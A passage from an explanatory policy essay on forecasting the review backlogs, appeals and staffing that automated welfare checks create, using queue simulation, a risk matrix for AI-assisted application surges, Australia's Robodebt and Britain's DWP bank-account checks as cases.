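The agency can simulate the queue using the dates and case types from the silent run and real review times from its records. A simulation shows problems that don't appear in yearly totals, such as delays when flags arrive in batches. If the agency raised its 5,000 flags in one annual run in January, the average file would wait about 21 weeks.

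A simulation assumes that reviewers keep working as they did before, but busy reviewers may start to skim. To find out, the agency has to overload some real reviewers, though one team is enough. It could screen 100,000 random files over a year and send the flagged ones to a team with a tenth of the review hours, while colleagues take over that team's other work. The team would get about 129 flagged files a week and finish 12, so after four weeks about 470 would be waiting. Managers could add a few files with known errors and see how soon reviewers stopped catching them. Payments would have to continue throughout, so that the experiment doesn't harm the people in the queue.

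A staged release also shows how claimants respond, including whether they phone, appeal or give up. The agency raises the number of flags in steps, and takes each new step only if the backlog and the error rate stay within its limits. Each step has to last long enough for appeals to come in, or the agency will expand before it knows how many claimants appeal. The agency should also choose at random which regions go first, so that it can compare them with the rest. Indiana's county-by-county rollout of its call centres allowed such a comparison.

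### A checklist for surges from outside

Silent running doesn't work for complaints and applications, because the agency can't observe messages that people haven't yet sent. For these, Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix with 13 factors. The first five concern how likely a flood is, and the rest concern how much damage it would do. The last column below applies the factors to applications for the invented agency's $500-a-month benefit, assuming people apply through a long online form.

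| Factor | Risk is higher if | The agency's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What AI agents can do | They can complete more of the procedure | Risk rising |
| 2. Who has access to them | The necessary tools are cheap or free | Text tools are free, the best agents aren't |
| 3. How the service takes submissions | Agents can use the channel easily | High: no interview |
| 4. Effort of applying | It is large and has kept people away | High: long form, many documents |
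| 5. Value to the applicant | It is large | High: $6,000 a year |
| 6–9. Efficiency and flexibility of the service | It can't absorb a surge, for example because it lacks standard data formats or digital identity checks | Depends on its computer systems |
| 10. Budget and entitlement rules | They are rigid | High: the law fixes who is entitled |
| 11. Legal duties to process each case | They are extensive | High: every applicant is owed a decision |
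| 12. Take-up the budget assumes | It is far below full take-up | Moderate: 80% |
| 13. Cost of each successful application | It is large | High: $6,000 a year |

The fourth factor may look the wrong way round, but a difficult form protects a service only until AI can fill it in.

The matrix has no weights, so it helps a government decide which services to examine first but won't forecast how many applications they will receive. Schmitz and colleagues think officials can start with two questions that require no prediction about AI: whether a successful submission is worth a lot of money, and whether the difficulty of submitting has been holding demand down. Their collection contains only services that someone thought AI had flooded, so it can't show whether services that weren't flooded would have scored lower.

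### Testing the method on Robodebt

By the end of its pilots in mid-2015, Australia's Department of Human Services had most of the figures needed for such a forecast. Its officers could review about 20,000 income mismatches a year, and the plan covered 866,857, or about 43 years of their work. If a person didn't respond, the system would calculate the debt from averaged income.

In 2014, Human Services compared debts based on averaging with the same debts worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In Human Services' 2015 pilots, 60% of people didn't respond, far more than the budget had assumed.

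At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases would have ended in the default, and up to about 490,000 of those people would have received a wrong debt. The number could have been lower, because some of the differences may have been small and averaging doesn't always produce a debt. The estimate is still close to what happened, since the government eventually promised refunds to about 381,000 people. The other 347,000 people would have replied, and if each had needed half an hour of staff time, that would have taken about 173,000 hours. This helps explain why the department later had to bring in temporary staff.

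Under a stopping rule, the error rate alone would have ended the project. The department knew the error rate before ministers considered the plan in March 2015, and it knew the response rate more than a year before the full launch. Staff drafted a brief on the pilots for the head of the department, but according to an e-mail from November 2015, it would go no further. The department was under pressure to find savings, and a better forecast might also have gone no further.

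### What the rules ask for

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme tried to make such figures harder to hide. Its recommendation 15.5 is that agencies document the basis for the assumptions behind any savings they expect from checking welfare payments, including the data sources. Recommendation 15.6 is that they give these documents to the finance department so it can test the assumptions.

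These rules would have exposed the response rate, because the budget depended on it. They would also have brought scrutiny to the department's estimates of the number and size of debts it would find, which turned out to be too high. But because the rules apply to the costing of a measure, work that falls on claimants, or on a tribunal with its own budget, could still be left out.

Other governments ask about the AI system itself. Canadian federal departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before automating decisions about people, and the score determines which safeguards they need. American federal agencies have to test AI that they class as "high-impact" and assess its likely effects before using it. The EU's AI Act provides for a fundamental rights assessment, in which public bodies describe how often they will use a high-risk system, whom it is likely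 to affect and how people will oversee it.

The European question about frequency comes closest to asking about downstream volume. But the invented agency could truthfully answer that it will screen every file once a year and that trained reviewers will oversee the results, without having to work out that the reviewers will have 22 minutes for each flag. It would be enough to also ask how many hours of work the system will create at each later stage and how many hours are available.

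### Britain's bank-account checks

Britain's new power to make banks report claimants' accounts is a good test of how governments estimate such effects in advance. The most detailed public forecast is DWP's *Third Party Data Gathering* (2023), an impact assessment for an earlier version of the power. DWP based it mainly on two exercises with high-street banks.

In 2017 one bank sent DWP 549 matches, of which 176 concerned savings and 58 concerned time abroad. Staff confirmed a problem in 58% of the savings cases and 66% of the time-abroad cases. That is about 140 confirmed cases, or 26% of all the matches if none of the others were confirmed. In 2022 a second bank counted the accounts that met the criteria, without identifying the account holders. Among 713,000 accounts that received one of three benefits, it found about 60,000 with too much in savings and 3,000 with signs that the holder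 had spent too long abroad.

If DWP had acted on all 63,000 flags from a single bank and the earlier hit rates had held, about 37,000 would have been right and 26,000 wrong. DWP planned to have staff screen out unpromising matches first, so it would have contacted fewer people, but the screening also takes staff time.

To forecast the number of problems found each year, DWP multiplied the number of claimants at the 15 largest banks by the share flagged, the share left after weeding and the hit rate. It then adjusted for a gradual start, from 2% of full volume in 2025/26 to 100% in 2030/31, and subtracted 5% for people who would find ways around the checks. It expected to save about £3.6 billion over ten years at a cost of £420 million.

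DWP considered the later stages. Most of the cost was for staff, including people to handle appeals and collect debts. It also forecast 74,000 more prosecutions over the ten years, 2,500 prison sentences and 23,000 applications for legal aid. It expected more appeals to the benefits tribunal but didn't say how many, and it didn't estimate how many people it would investigate without finding anything wrong.

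The staffing forecast depends on the work shrinking quickly. Forecast operating costs fall from £60 million in 2030/31 to £20 million two years later, while yearly savings stay above £500 million. DWP assumed that each year's search would turn up some cases it had already dealt with. If the banks keep sending more new cases than it assumed, DWP will have to find more staff or let a backlog build up.

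Parts of the forecast rest on weak evidence. Universal credit made up 58% of the accounts in the 2022 exercise but wasn't included in the 2017 one, so DWP used another benefit's hit rate for it. DWP also warned that the 2017 cases weren't a random sample and that their hit rates were probably too high. The share of accounts flagged is uncertain too. A bank that ran similar criteria in 2015, on a different mix of benefits, found 4.8% of claimants at risk, compared with 8.8% in 2022.

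The government's assessment of the bill that became law relied on the same two exercises, according to *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises impact assessments. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025), a minister estimated that the checks would save about £950 million over the forecast period.

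DWP is introducing the checks gradually, starting with a small number of institutions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations*. The RPC notes that one aim of this trial period, in 2026–27, is to find out how much work the checks create for DWP. That makes it a better test than an ordinary pilot. If one large bank can produce 63,000 flags, even a few banks could create a lot of work for DWP's staff, provided DWP accepts every flag. But DWP gave the committee no plan for monitoring the checks once they are fully running, when the load will be highest.

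Sullivan explains in *Benefits and banks* where wrong flags are likely to come from. Banks may report accounts that belong to landlords who receive a tenant's rent directly, though DWP promises to delete those. A claimant may be holding money in trust for someone else, or have a balance that includes this month's wages, which don't yet count as savings. DWP must consider what else it knows about the claimant before suspending a payment, but the law doesn't require it to contact the person, and nobody can appeal against a suspension.

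An independent reviewer will examine whether the checks identify incorrect payments, but not how DWP's existing procedures deal with those payments. Sullivan works for CPAG, which regularly hears of long suspensions under those procedures. The reviewer could therefore conclude that the checks work well while the harm occurs at the next stage.

It is too early to compare any of this with experience. DWP couldn't begin until it published its code of practice in May 2026, and no results from live use seem to be public yet. In January 2026 a minister promised an updated impact assessment within 12 months of the law's approval, a period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to UK Parliament records. An update that gave the number of flags per bank, the share that staff confirmed and the time each flag took would let outsiders do the invented agency's calculation with real figures.

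### Why careful forecasts still go wrong

People change their behaviour once they know about a check. Claimants could spread their savings over several banks to stay under the £16,000 limit at each. DWP assumed, based on its own staff's judgement, that it would lose 5% of the cases this way. Its model compounds the loss over the years, so raising the assumption to 10% cuts the net benefit by 27%, and raising it to about 21% eliminates the benefit. DWP can respond by changing the criteria, which it keeps secret, but a lower savings limit would also flag more people who have done nothing wrong.

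Adaptation can also increase the work, for instance when people who are allowed only one complaint put several grievances into it. A forecast should therefore cover hours per case as well as the number of cases.

Experience with a similar programme helps, but less than one might hope. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* reports that DWP's Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-check existing claims, found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25, compared with an expected 24%. At that rate, staff have to review 20% more claims to find the same number of errors. Yet the programme saved £581 million over three years, 11% more than expected. Judged by savings alone, the forecast would have looked slightly cautious, even though more people than planned were going through reviews that found no error.

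It can also be hard to tell why a forecast failed. If the invented agency's appeals double in the year it starts using AI, the cause might be worse decisions, chatbots that help people appeal, or a rise in rents that makes every demand harder to pay. An agency that introduced the system in some regions first could compare appeals there with appeals elsewhere. But chatbots reached every region at once, so this comparison can't isolate their effect, and the agency's forecasts of complaints will remain less certain than its forecasts of flags.
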